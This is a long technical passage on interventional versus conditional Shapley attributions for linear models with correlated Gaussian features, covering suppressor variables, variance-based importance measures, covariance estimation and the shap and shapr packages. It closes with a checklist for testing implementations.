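Supporters of the conditional version say that it reflects the model's dependence on the information a feature communicates, as opposed to its "algebraic dependence". *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) quotes this distinction from a 2021 paper by Jethani and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues link the idea to earlier work by Adler and colleagues, who measured a feature's indirect influence by how well the other features predict it. On this view, credit for an unused feature is useful because it can reveal a proxy, for example when a lender uses postcodes in place of race. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with the view of Merrick and Taly, who found it paradoxical to attribute influence to a feature that cannot change the output.

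*Explaining by Removing* (2020) found that attribution methods have exact information-theoretic interpretations only when they average removed features over their conditional distribution. For the linear model, the conditional value function v(S) predicts the model's output from the features in S with the smallest possible mean squared error. The interventional value function does not minimize this error. Given a postcode index of 1, it predicts a score of 0, although applicants with that index score 1.6 on average.

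A conditional attribution measures how far, and in which direction, learning a feature's value moves the expected prediction, averaged over the orderings. φ2 is therefore not a measure of how much information the postcode carries. Knowing the postcode reduces the variance of the score from 4 to 1.44, whatever the postcode is, but the credit, 0.8x2, depends on the postcode and is zero for an average one. Similarly, income determines the score completely, yet the applicant's income receives −0.8.

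*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) offers a compromise in which the axiom requires zero credit only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data varies with the feature. A Gaussian density varies with each of its features, even when they are independent, so the revised axiom never requires zero credit for a Gaussian feature.

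Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how uncertain inputs affect a simulation's output, ran into the same issue when they divided the output's variance, instead of single predictions, among the inputs. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017), an input that is not in the model receives part of the variance if it is correlated with one that is. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls this "Shapley's joke". According to that paper, such credit can be valuable for deciding which inputs to investigate first, but it is a drawback for finding inputs that are safe to ignore. For the second purpose, the paper proposes a different rule, which divides the variance in proportion to the inputs' contributions and can detect inputs that the model does not use.

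In genomics, van de Wiel and colleagues similarly object to judging genes by how much a model's accuracy drops without them, because correlated clinical variables can make up for the loss even if the genes are equally important for the outcome. They want an explanation to spread effects over correlated variables. A rule that gives no credit to unused features would hinder this, especially with sparse models, which set many coefficients to zero.

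### Suppressor variables

The Dummy axiom rules out credit for features the model doesn't use, but a model can use a feature that has no relation to the target. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise, and a second measures only the noise. The second reading alone gives no information about the signal, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal exactly, so a good model has a coefficient of −1 for the second reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another feature.

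Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the attributions for a classification problem of this kind. The target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

x1 = z + η1

x2 = η2

The noise terms η1 and η2 are jointly Gaussian with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The second feature, the suppressor, is independent of the target, but the best classifier is f(x) = αx1 − α(cs1/s2)x2, where α = 1/√(1 + (cs1/s2)²) makes the squared coefficients sum to 1. If cs1/s2 exceeds 2, the suppressor's coefficient is more than twice the informative feature's in magnitude.

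The interventional attributions are

φ1 = αx1

φ2 = −α(cs1/s2)x2

and the conditional ones are

φ1 = αx1 − (αc²/2)h(x1) − (αcs1/(2s2))x2

φ2 = (αc²/2)h(x1) − (αcs1/(2s2))x2

Here h(x1) is the expected noise in the first feature given that feature's value. Wilming and colleagues write it with a sigmoid function, and it simplifies to h(x1) = x1 − tanh(x1/s1²).

Both methods credit the suppressor whenever c is not zero. Wilming and colleagues count this as a failure because they define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. That standard is demanding for the interventional method, which describes how the classifier's output changes when an input is changed. The classifier uses x2, so changing x2 would change its output. Still, the result shows that users should not read a large interventional attribution as evidence that the feature is related to the target.

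The conditional attribution of the suppressor is also nonzero, even though the average output given x2 alone is zero for every x2. This average is zero because the direct effect of x2 exactly cancels the change it implies in the expected contribution of x1. The suppressor therefore adds nothing when it comes first, and receives all its credit from the ordering where x1 is already known and x2 helps to separate signal from noise. By contrast, an unused feature that is correlated with a used one adds something when it comes first and nothing when it comes last.

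| | Unused feature correlated with a used one | Suppressor variable |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | zero | nonzero |
| Changes the expected output when it comes first | yes | no |
| Changes the expected output when it comes last | no | yes |
| Interventional attribution | zero | nonzero |
| Conditional attribution | nonzero | nonzero |

The function h is needed because the features are Gaussian only within each class. Across both classes, x1 follows a mixture of two normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, and the expected value of x2 given x1 is not linear in x1. The formulas from the earlier sections therefore don't apply exactly. With s1 = s2 = 1 and c = 0.75, the classifier is f(x) = 0.8x1 − 0.6x2. For x = (1, 1), the output is 0.2 and the attributions are as follows.

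| Method | Feature 1 | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Conditional, exact | 0.446 | −0.246 |
| Conditional, treating all the data as jointly Gaussian | 0.388 | −0.188 |

The last row uses the overall covariance matrix, which amounts to replacing h(1) = 0.238 with 0.5, and still adds up to 0.2. Pooled data from two classes often have this shape, such as when a bank combines borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted.

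If the features really are jointly Gaussian and standardised, a suppressor's coefficient is β2 = −ρβ1, and the formula for two features reduces to

φ2 = ½β2(x2 − ρx1)

This is half of the suppressor's coefficient times the part of its value that x1 does not predict.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how such credit can mislead people even when there is no particular model to explain. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and is unrelated to diabetes. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. A reading of 133 implies a 47 percent probability of diabetes after an average breakfast, but only about 2 percent if the patient ate 85 units of carbohydrates,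 because the breakfast then explains the reading. High carbohydrate intake therefore tends to receive a negative conditional attribution, which wrongly suggests that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Their remedy is to condition only on the feature being scored and to treat the features already in the coalition as set by intervention. A glucose reading set by hand carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate intake receives zero credit. Glucose keeps its credit, including the benefit of correcting for breakfast. The method requires a causal diagram of the features and the target, and it assumes that the diagram includes all important common causes. Two data sets with the same means and covariances can have different diagrams, so μ and Σ are not enough to compute these attributions.

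## Averaging the attributions over a population

A bank may also want to rank its features by how much they matter across all applicants. It can average the absolute values of each feature's attributions. The attributions themselves average to zero for every feature, because v(S) averages to the mean prediction over the population for every coalition S. The bank can also use the covariance between each feature's attribution and the prediction, which statisticians call the "Shapley effect" when the attributions are conditional.

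### Mean absolute attributions

The usual choice, described for example in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), is the mean absolute attribution. For a linear model with Gaussian features it has an exact formula. Like the gap between them, both kinds of attribution are Gaussian with mean 0, so their mean absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times their standard deviation. The interventional attribution βi(Xi − μi) has standard deviation |βi|σi, so

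mean |φi| = √(2/π)|βi|σi

For the conditional attribution, the matrix form gives the variance βᵀMi(Σ) Σ Mi(Σ)ᵀβ. With two standardised features this becomes

Var(φ1) = β1²(1 − 3ρ²/4) + ρβ1β2(1 − ρ²/2) + β2²ρ²/4

For the second bank, with β = (2, 1) and ρ = 0.6, the mean absolute interventional attributions are 1.60 for income and 0.80 for postcode. The conditional ones are 1.59 and 1.15. These means are not shares of the score's typical distance from its average. The conditional pair, for example, adds up to 2.74, but that distance is only 2.17.

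If β2 = 0, the attribution variances are (1 − 3ρ²/4)β1² for the used feature and ρ²β1²/4 for the unused one. The unused feature's mean absolute attribution is therefore √(2/π)|ρβ1|/2. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives the same two variances as importance measures but rejects them because a feature's importance then depends on ρ and on the other feature's coefficient. It also notes that these variances can rank a feature with coefficient 1 below an independent feature with coefficient 0.5. It favors a measure equal to βi².

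This happens, for example, if f(x) = x1 − x2 + 0.5x3 and the first two features have a correlation of 0.9. The mean absolute conditional attribution is 0.19 for feature 1 and 0.40 for feature 3. That ranking is easy to defend, however, because more than half of the variation in the predictions comes from feature 3. The first two features almost cancel, so x1 − x2 has a variance of only 0.2, while 0.5x3 has a variance of 0.25.

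### The covariance with the prediction

The attributions add up to the prediction minus its average, so their covariances with the prediction add up to Var(f). Dividing each covariance by Var(f) gives shares that sum to 1.

For interventional attributions,

Cov(φi, f) = βi Cov(Xi, f)

For the second bank, this is 2 × 2.6 = 5.2 for income and 1 × 2.2 = 2.2 for postcode, or 70 and 30 percent of the variance of 7.4.

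The covariance can also be negative. If the correlation were −0.6 instead, postcode would receive 1 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.2 and income 2.8, out of a total variance of 2.6. The income term has a variance of 4, and adding the postcode term lowers the total to 2.6 because the two terms tend to offset each other. Owen and Prieur object to negative importance in a related method because a feature that the model does not use would then rank above one that it uses.

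Conditional attributions avoid this problem. To see why, split the prediction into two parts, f = E[f | XS] + r. Among cases with the same values of the features in S, the remainder r averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with every function of those features, including E[f | XS]. Therefore

Cov(E[f | XS], f) = Var(E[f | XS])

The conditional attribution is a weighted average of differences between such expectations, which gives

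Cov(φi, f) = ∑ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [Var(E[f | X_S∪{i}]) − Var(E[f | XS])], summed over all S without i

Knowing an extra feature never reduces the explained variance, so no term is negative. This argument doesn't require linearity or Gaussian features. The right-hand side is a Shapley value where a coalition's value is the variance it explains. *Regional Explanations* (2026) contrasts these nonnegative terms with single predictions, where marginal contributions can cancel.

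Two methods can give different attributions for each person but the same average over the population. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) squares the distance between v(S) and the average prediction before computing Shapley values. For the second bank's applicant with x = (1, 2), this gives income an attribution of ½(2.6² + 4² − 4.4²) = 1.7, whereas multiplying the ordinary attribution by the score gives 1.1 × 4 = 4.4. Averaged over all applicants, both methods give 4.66.

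### Shapley effects for a linear model

Art Owen proposed dividing explained variance in this way in 2014, for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum recommended it for dependent inputs in 2016 and called the results Shapley effects. For a linear function of Gaussian features, they follow from the squared formula of Owen and Prieur mentioned earlier, which Iooss and Prieur restate as a share of the total in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*:

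Shi = (1/Var(f)) ∑ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · Cov(Xi, f | XS)²/Var(Xi | XS), summed over all S without i

A program that already has the matrices Mi(Σ) can compute the same number as βᵀMi(Σ)Σβ/Var(f).

With two standardised features,

Var(f) × Sh1 = β1²(1 − ρ²/2) + ρβ1β2 + β2²ρ²/2

For the second bank, income's share is 3.28 + 1.2 + 0.18 = 4.66, or 63 percent of the variance, and postcode's is the other 37 percent. The value 4.66 is also the midpoint between the variance income explains on its own, (β1 + ρβ2)² = 6.76, and the variance it adds when postcode is already known, β1²(1 − ρ²) = 2.56.

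Iooss and Prieur call this position between the two the "sandwich effect". They show that it can fail for three inputs if the model contains an interaction. It can also fail in a purely linear model. In the earlier example, both variances are zero for the regional price level, but its Shapley effect is 3.4 percent.

When β2 = 0, the unused feature still gets a share of ρ²/2, which is 18 percent at ρ = 0.6 and 32 percent at ρ = 0.8, and approaches 50 percent as ρ approaches 1. Iooss and Prieur argue that an analyst can safely fix a feature whose Shapley effect is close to zero. But a large effect doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

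Owen and Prieur describe the share of the more important of two Gaussian features as moving steadily towards one half as |ρ| increases. This is true if ρβ1β2 is positive. But with β = (2, 1) and a negative correlation, income's share rises from 80 percent at ρ = 0 to 87.5 percent at ρ = −0.5 before falling towards 50 percent.

All four measures rank the feature with the larger |βi| first when there are two standardised features that are not exact copies, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose another bank uses f(x) = x1 + 0.5x3, where x1 is income, x3 is years in the current job, and x3 is independent of the other features. The explanation also lists the postcode index, which has a correlation of 0.9 with income.

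| Measure | Income | Postcode (unused) | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute interventional attribution | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute conditional attribution | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Interventional covariance, as a share | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Shapley effect | 48% | 32% | 20% |

The two conditional measures rank postcode and years in job in opposite orders. Postcode's attributions have a slightly smaller mean absolute value but a larger covariance with the score. They follow the score more closely because postcode is a good proxy for income. A ranking described only as "conditional Shapley importance" is therefore ambiguous.

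### The older LMG measure

Statisticians were dividing variance this way decades before machine learning researchers became interested in it. In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold divided R², the proportion of the outcome's variance that a linear regression explains, among the regressors. Their measure, now called LMG, is the increase in R² when a regressor enters the regression, averaged over all orderings of the regressors.

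*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) explains the two-regressor case with overlapping circles. Let a be the variance that only the first regressor explains, c the variance that only the second explains, and b the variance they share. LMG gives a + b/2 to the first and c + b/2 to the second. For the second bank's scores, a = 2.56, b = 4.2 and c = 0.64, which again gives 4.66 and 2.74.

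When regressors are correlated, the squared correlations with the outcome count b twice. Il Idrissi and colleagues say that the squared standardised coefficients do this, but here those are 4 and 1, and their sum of 5 is less than the variance of 7.4.

LMG explains the outcome, while a Shapley effect explains the model's predictions. For a least-squares regression the two differ only by a constant factor. The residuals are uncorrelated with every regressor, so regressing the outcome on some of the features gives the same fitted values as regressing the full model's predictions on them. If one computes the Shapley effects from the sample covariance matrix, then

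LMGi = R² × Shi

If the second bank's regression had an R² of 0.5, LMG would be 0.315 for income and 0.185 for postcode. Owen and Prieur suggest another way to include the noise, which is to treat the error term as an extra feature with a coefficient of 1. Since this term is independent of the other features, its attribution is its variance.

The same averaging works for other measures of performance. van de Wiel and colleagues applied it to the C-index, which measures how often a model ranks pairs of patients correctly and equals 0.5 for guessing. Their best model for colorectal cancer scored 0.754 on 169 test patients. Refitting it without the genetic variables lowered the score only to 0.731, because correlated clinical variables made up for much of the loss. However, averaging over all orderings attributed 0.130 of the model's 0.254 improvement over guessing to the genetic variables and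 0.091 to disease stage.

### Proportional marginal effects

Some analysts want the shares of variance to add up to 1 and unused features to have a share of zero. In regression, the second requirement is called the exclusion property, and LMG violates it. Feldman proposed an alternative in 2005, proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD). Margot Herin and colleagues extended PMVD to nonlinear models in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*.

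With two features, their rule first gives each feature what it adds last, a or c, and then divides the shared part b in proportion to those amounts instead of equally. For the second bank, a and c are in the ratio 4 to 1, so income receives 2.56 + 3.36 = 5.92 and postcode 0.64 + 0.84 = 1.48. The shares are 80 and 20 percent. Since a = β1²(1 − ρ²) and c = β2²(1 − ρ²), the correlation cancels:

PMEi = βi²/(β1² + β2²)

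An unused feature adds nothing when it comes last, so it also receives none of the shared part.

With more features, the rule still averages over orderings but weights them unequally. The value of a coalition is now the variance that would remain if every feature outside it were known. Each ordering's weight is 1 divided by the product of the values of the coalitions formed as features are added in that order. Herin and colleagues handle values of zero by taking a limit. Assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, they prove that features the model does not need receive zero and all others receive a positive share.

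The table compares the rules for the earlier model f(x) = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 with all correlations equal to 0.5.

| Share of the variance | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional covariance | 14% | 32% | 54% |
| Shapley effect | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| Proportional marginal effect | 7% | 30% | 63% |

Proportional marginal effects give very little importance to features with tiny coefficients. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives the example f(x) = x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, where features 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.9 and feature 2 is independent. Feature 3 has a Shapley effect of 20 percent but a proportional marginal effect of 0.00005 percent.

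However, the rule lacks some properties of Shapley's rule. One is balanced contributions: removing either of two features changes the other's share by the same amount. Herin and colleagues instead require the shares to change by the same ratio. Their rule still divides the whole variance, but it is not linear in the value function. Its ordering weights depend on β and Σ, so its shares are not the covariances of the usual conditional attributions with the prediction.

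It also discards the information about proxies. In the table with the unused postcode, the proportional marginal effects are 80, 0 and 20 percent, and an auditor could not learn from them that postcode predicts the score almost as well as income does. Herin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both measures. If a feature has a large Shapley effect but a proportional marginal effect of zero, the model doesn't use it, but it is correlated with a feature the model does use. A linear model's coefficients already show which features are unused, so reporting both measures is most helpful when the model is a black box.

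Unused features are harder to detect in noisy data. Cho and Joseph point out that the estimated variance an unused feature adds is rarely exactly zero, and that noise in the outcome can inflate it. Their method first selects the features that appear to matter, then computes proportional marginal effects for those and sets the rest to zero. This also reduces the number of coalitions, but the result depends on selecting the right features.

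Another drawback of proportional marginal effects is that they can be unstable when features are nearly copies. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.99, a new sample could change the fitted coefficients from (1.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 1.2). The proportional marginal effects would then switch from 69 and 31 percent to 31 and 69, while the Shapley effects would stay within half a percentage point of 50 percent for both features. If the features become exact copies, the limiting rule gives each of them half, even if one has a coefficient of zero.

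## Estimating the covariance and checking the computation

A bank has to estimate the means and covariances of its applicants' features from data. It knows β, because the attributions explain the model as fitted, whether or not its coefficients are good. Interventional attributions require estimates of only the n means. Conditional attributions also require the n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries of Σ, so with 20 features the bank has to estimate 230 numbers instead of 20.

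The usual estimates are the sample mean and the sample covariance matrix. Suppose the second bank computes them from 100 applicants. For its applicant with x = (1, 2), the interventional attribution of income is 2, with a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2 that comes from estimating the mean. The conditional attribution is 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.25, and more than half of that variance comes from estimating the means. With 10,000 applicants, both standard errors are ten times smaller.

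The sample also has to come from the right population. If the bank uses only the applicants it accepted, the attributions explain how a score differs from the average accepted applicant's score.

### Near-duplicate features and shrinkage

Suppose the features include income and two house price indices from different providers. The indices have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and 0.5 with income. The Gaussian formula for predicting income from both indices uses the inverse of the indices' covariance matrix. This inverse has entries of about 50 and −50, which magnify small errors in the estimated covariances.

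| Correlations of the indices with income | Regression coefficients | Predicted income, indices (1, 1) | Predicted income, indices (1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Estimated: 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.25, −0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Estimated, then shrunk by 5% | 0.40, 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

With 100 cases, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.6, so errors like those in the second row are not unusual. They cancel for most applicants, whose two indices are almost equal, but matter when the indices disagree. A difference of 0.3 is about two standard deviations here. With only two features, the problem doesn't arise because the formula only requires inverting one-by-one matrices.

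The full sample covariance matrix has no inverse when there are at least as many features as cases, which is common with genetic data.

Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance matrix with a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix. A common choice keeps the sample variances and multiplies every covariance by 1 − λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.05, the correlation between the two indices falls from 0.99 to 0.94, and the coefficients move most of the way back to their true values.

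This kind of shrinkage biases the conditional attributions towards the interventional ones. With two features, it multiplies the gap between them by 1 − λ, so λ = 0.05 changes a gap of −0.9 to −0.855. With λ = 1, all correlations are zero and the two attributions coincide. An analyst can choose λ by testing how well the resulting v(S) predicts f(x) on held-out cases. Treating near-duplicates as one feature avoids the problem.

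### When the features are not Gaussian

The formulas for individual attributions need only one condition, that the expected values of the unknown features are linear in the known values. Elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipses around the mean, meet this condition, as Goldwasser and Hooker noted. To see why, let R be the difference between the unknown features and their linear prediction. The density depends only on (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), which splits into one term for the known features and one quadratic in R. So R and −R are equally likely whatever the known values are, and R averages zero.

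The heavy tails of a multivariate t-distribution therefore don't change the formulas, but they make Σ harder to estimate. With 5 degrees of freedom, estimating a correlation to a given precision takes about three times as many cases as with Gaussian data.

Skewed features often violate the condition. Suppose the logarithms of income and house price are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. Among people whose log income is 2 standard deviations below average, the average house price is 0.41 times the population's median price. The linear formula gives 0.92, even with the correct means and covariances. A Gaussian copula handles this case. It converts each feature to a normal scale, draws the unknown features from their conditional Gaussian distribution on that scale, and converts the draws back. Since the conversion is nonlinear, one has to average the converted draws instead of converting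 the conditional mean.

The Gaussian assumption also fails for features with two peaks. In one experiment, Aas and colleagues drew three features from an equal mixture of two Gaussian distributions. If the peaks of features 1 and 3 are at −3 and 3, a person with x1 = 5 almost certainly belongs to the upper group. Within that group, the two features have a correlation of only 0.2, so the expected value of feature 3 is 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4. Using the overall covariance matrix gives 4.6 instead, because that matrix combines the difference between the groups with the relationship inside them.

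Categories have no natural numerical scale, and the Gaussian formula can be wrong even for binary features. It gives the correct conditional mean when only one binary feature is known, because a straight line always fits two points. But suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coin tosses, coded as 0 or 1, and X3 is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. All the pairwise correlations are zero, so the formula predicts 0.5 for X3 even when both tosses are known, although together they determine X3.

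### The shap and shapr packages

In the Python package shap, LinearExplainer can compute both attributions. The user chooses between them with a "masker", an object that determines how the program fills in unknown features. According to the current SHAP documentation, the maskers correspond to the attributions as follows.

| Masker | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Independent | Interventional |
| Partition | Interventional |
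| Impute | Conditional |

Older code often sets this with the feature_perturbation option, but that option is deprecated in SHAP and planned for removal. Because the explainer uses only the mean and covariance of the background data, it also accepts them directly, so the user can supply a shrunk covariance matrix.

For conditional attributions, LinearExplainer estimates the matrices in the matrix form by sampling, with 1,000 samples by default, so the results have some sampling error even for three features, where an exact calculation needs only eight coalitions. Accounting for correlations makes the attributions less sensitive to how a model divides weight between similar features. Contrary to the documentation, it doesn't prevent all problems with collinearity, because near-duplicate features still make the inverse of Σ_SS unstable.

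The R package shapr focuses on conditional attributions. *Package 'shapr'*, by Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, documents version 1.1.0, built in October 2026. With approach = "gaussian", the user can supply a mean and covariance matrix in place of the sample estimates. The "independence" approach gives the interventional attributions. Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian research institute that develops shapr, has renamed the Python version from shaprpy to pyshapr.

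Several defaults matter for a linear model:

- The Gaussian approach averages up to 1,000 random draws for each coalition, which a linear model doesn't need. For the second bank's applicant, this adds noise with a standard deviation of at most about 0.03. The "regression_separate" approach uses linear regression by default, which gives the same v(S) as the Gaussian formula without the noise.
- With more than five features, the package switches to the iterative sampling described earlier. Setting iterative = FALSE and leaving the maximum number of coalitions unset makes it use all of them.
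- The user has to supply the average prediction, phi0. The manual suggests the mean outcome in the training data, which for a least-squares regression with an intercept equals the mean prediction. For attributions of log odds, phi0 must be the average log odds.

The source code by Jullum and Olsen, in *R/approach_gaussian.R*, stops if any feature is categorical and replaces the sample covariance matrix with a nearby positive definite one if any eigenvalue is at most 0.000001. This repair is not a substitute for shrinkage, since two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99 have a smallest eigenvalue of 0.01, far above the threshold. The eigenvalues also depend on the features' units. A feature with a standard deviation below 0.001 triggers the repair even if it is uncorrelated with the others, so it is safer to standardise first.

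### How many orderings to sample

When there are too many features for an exact calculation, sampling orderings adds another source of error, which grows with the correlation. Given the standard deviations reported earlier for the three-feature model of Chen and colleagues, a standard error of 0.01 in feature 1's attribution would require about 19,000 orderings at ρ = 0.5 and 80,000 as ρ approaches 1. Sampling is unnecessary with three features, which have only six orderings, but the error grows with the correlation in the same way when there are thirty.

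Pairing each ordering with its reverse means far fewer orderings are needed, because a feature that comes early in one comes late in the other. In this example, pairing cuts the number to about 4,400 at ρ = 0.5 and 40,000 near ρ = 1. The shapr package similarly pairs each sampled coalition with the set of features outside it. According to *shapr*, 2025 experiments by Olsen and Jullum showed that pairing and corrected weights together match the accuracy of the standard sampling method with 5 to 50 percent of the coalitions.

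Chen and colleagues also reported that 1,000 samples took six hours on a 2018 MacBook Pro for data with 1,000 genes. That time is due more to their implementation than to the problem itself. The Cholesky method described earlier needs roughly n³/3 operations per ordering, or about 330 billion for 1,000 orderings of 1,000 genes, which a current laptop can do in minutes.

### Comparing conditional estimators

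The experiment with Gaussian features discussed earlier was the first of six that Aas and colleagues ran with three features. They combined three feature distributions with two models, a linear regression and a tree-based model of a piecewise constant function. The Gaussian method was generally best for Gaussian features under both models. For features with two peaks, "empirical" methods did better than the Gaussian method, and their advantage was largest when the peaks were far apart. These methods average over training cases, giving more weight to cases whose known features are closer to those of the explained case. For skewed, heavy-tailed features and the tree-based model, the Gaussian and copula methods did better as the skew increased.

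With ten skewed features and a tree-based model, a combination worked best.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Independence | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical for up to three known features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

The empirical method works well when few features are known, because many training cases are similar to the explained one. With seven known features, hardly any training cases match closely, so even a wrong Gaussian assumption is better than averaging over poor matches.

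These results date from 2019, and newer estimators are more flexible. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN predicts new cases from a table of examples without retraining, so it can estimate v(S) for each coalition by predicting the model's output from the features in S.

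In a simulation with eight Gaussian features and a nonlinear model, methods that assume a Gaussian or similar distribution remained the most accurate. They were notably worse when the features followed a skewed Burr distribution.

For real data, the true attributions are unknown, so the paper scores each method by MSE_v, the average squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S) over coalitions and test cases. The exact conditional value function minimises this score, but the minimum is not zero. For the second bank at ρ = 0.6, it scores 1.6 and the interventional value function scores 2.5. The score can therefore be used to rank conditional estimators, but it does not show how close the best one is to the truth, and it is not a valid test of interventional attributions.

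| Method | Abalone (nonlinear model) | Diabetes (linear model) | Wine (random forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Linear regression for each coalition | 1.68 | 0.126 | 0.146 |
| Random forest for each coalition | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN for each coalition | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.129 |

The diabetes column is the relevant one for a linear model because the paper explains a partial least squares regression there, which is linear in the features. TabPFN improves on plain linear regression by less than 1 percent in that column, but it took nearly 14 minutes even with a graphics processor, compared with 1.9 seconds for linear regression. The conditional means in these data are apparently so close to linear that a more flexible method can improve the results only slightly.

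### Confidence intervals under high correlation

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives confidence intervals for a population-wide importance measure. For the exact conditional value function, this measure equals the Shapley effect times the variance of the predictions. The method fits a Gaussian copula to part of the data, evaluates it on the rest, and averages over sampled feature orderings.

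Gnasso tested the 95 percent intervals on the linear model f(x) = 2x1 + x2 + x3 with five Gaussian features and 500 cases. When the features were independent, the intervals contained the true value in 91 to 96 percent of the samples. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73 percent for feature 1 and 68 percent for feature 2. In another test at the same correlation, the intervals got worse with more data.

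| Cases | Actual standard deviation, feature 1 | Estimated standard error | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 46% |

The sampled orderings are a more likely cause of this than Σ_SS becoming nearly singular, which is Gnasso's explanation. Feature 1 explains a variance of 8.41 if it comes before feature 2 and 0.76 if it comes after, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 3.8 across orderings. The method splits the data into three parts and samples 30 orderings. If each part uses its own 30 orderings for all of its cases, the sampling adds a standard error of 3.8/√90 = 0.40, which does not shrink as the number of cases grows. Combining this with the estimated standard errors gives standard deviations of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the actual ones in the table.

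If this explanation is right, pairing each ordering with its reverse would solve the problem in this design, because only the first two features are correlated and feature 1 precedes feature 2 in exactly one ordering of each pair. Gnasso recommends either reporting one importance for the whole group of features when correlations reach about 0.9 or estimating the variance by bootstrapping.

### Exact answers as tests and corrections

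The linear Gaussian case has an exact answer, so it can be used to test any program that estimates conditional attributions. The earlier example with three equally correlated features is convenient because it gives both sets of attributions for x = (1, 0, −1). This individual is a better test than x = (1, 1, 1), for whom both methods give feature 2 the same attribution.

Gnasso ran a similar test on the model f(x) = 2x1 + x3, which does not use x2, a feature that had a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The exact importance of x2 is 1.28 under the conditional definition and 0 under the interventional one, and the estimates averaged 1.25 and 0.00.

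The exact answer can also reduce the sampling error for other models, as in the method of Goldwasser and Hooker described earlier. Statisticians call this a control variate, and the correction is

corrected estimate = model estimate − c × (linear estimate − exact linear value)

If the linear estimate is too high by chance, the model estimate probably is too, and the correction lowers it. The value of c that minimizes the variance is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the linear one. With this c, the variance of the corrected estimate is 1 − r² times the original, where r is the correlation between the two estimates. That is 19 percent of the original variance for r = 0.9 and 75 percent for r = 0.5. If the model is linear, r is 1 and the corrected estimate is exact.

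Goldwasser and Hooker explained 40 cases from each data set 50 times, sampling 1,000 coalitions each time. For a neural network trained on German credit data, they added up how many places the features moved in the importance ranking between two runs. The correction reduced the average total from about 60 to about 20.

The correction reduces only sampling noise, so it cannot help if the Gaussian assumption gives the wrong conditional means. With many features, one also has to estimate the linear model's matrices by sampling, and any error in them carries over to every corrected estimate.

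### A checklist

These tests take a few minutes and catch most programming errors.

1. **The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction.** A failure usually means that the weights are wrong, that a coalition is missing, or that the program has mixed log odds with probabilities. The sum is correct for any covariance matrix, so passing this test says nothing about Σ. In shapr the target is f(x) − phi0, so phi0 needs its own check.
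2. **Both attributions agree when all correlations are zero.** After setting every covariance to zero, the two should match exactly, apart from any sampling noise. A larger difference means that the two calculations use different means or coefficients. Simulated independent data give only approximate agreement, because sample correlations are never exactly zero. For the second bank's applicant and 1,000 cases, a gap of about 0.05 is normal.
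3. **Perfect copies receive equal conditional credit.** Since exact copies make Σ singular, a correlation of 0.9999 is more practical. With coefficients (2, 0) and both values equal to 1, the attributions should be 1.0001 and 0.9999. A result of (2, 0) means that the program computed interventional attributions. Any other clear inequality suggests too few sampled orderings, since whichever copy comes first receives nearly all the credit in that ordering. Adding a third feature correlated with both also tests the matrix inverse.
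4. **A change of units changes nothing.** If one multiplies a feature by 100 and divides its coefficient by 100, both kinds of attribution should stay the same. A failure means that the program mixes raw and standardised quantities, or that a numerical threshold depends on the units.
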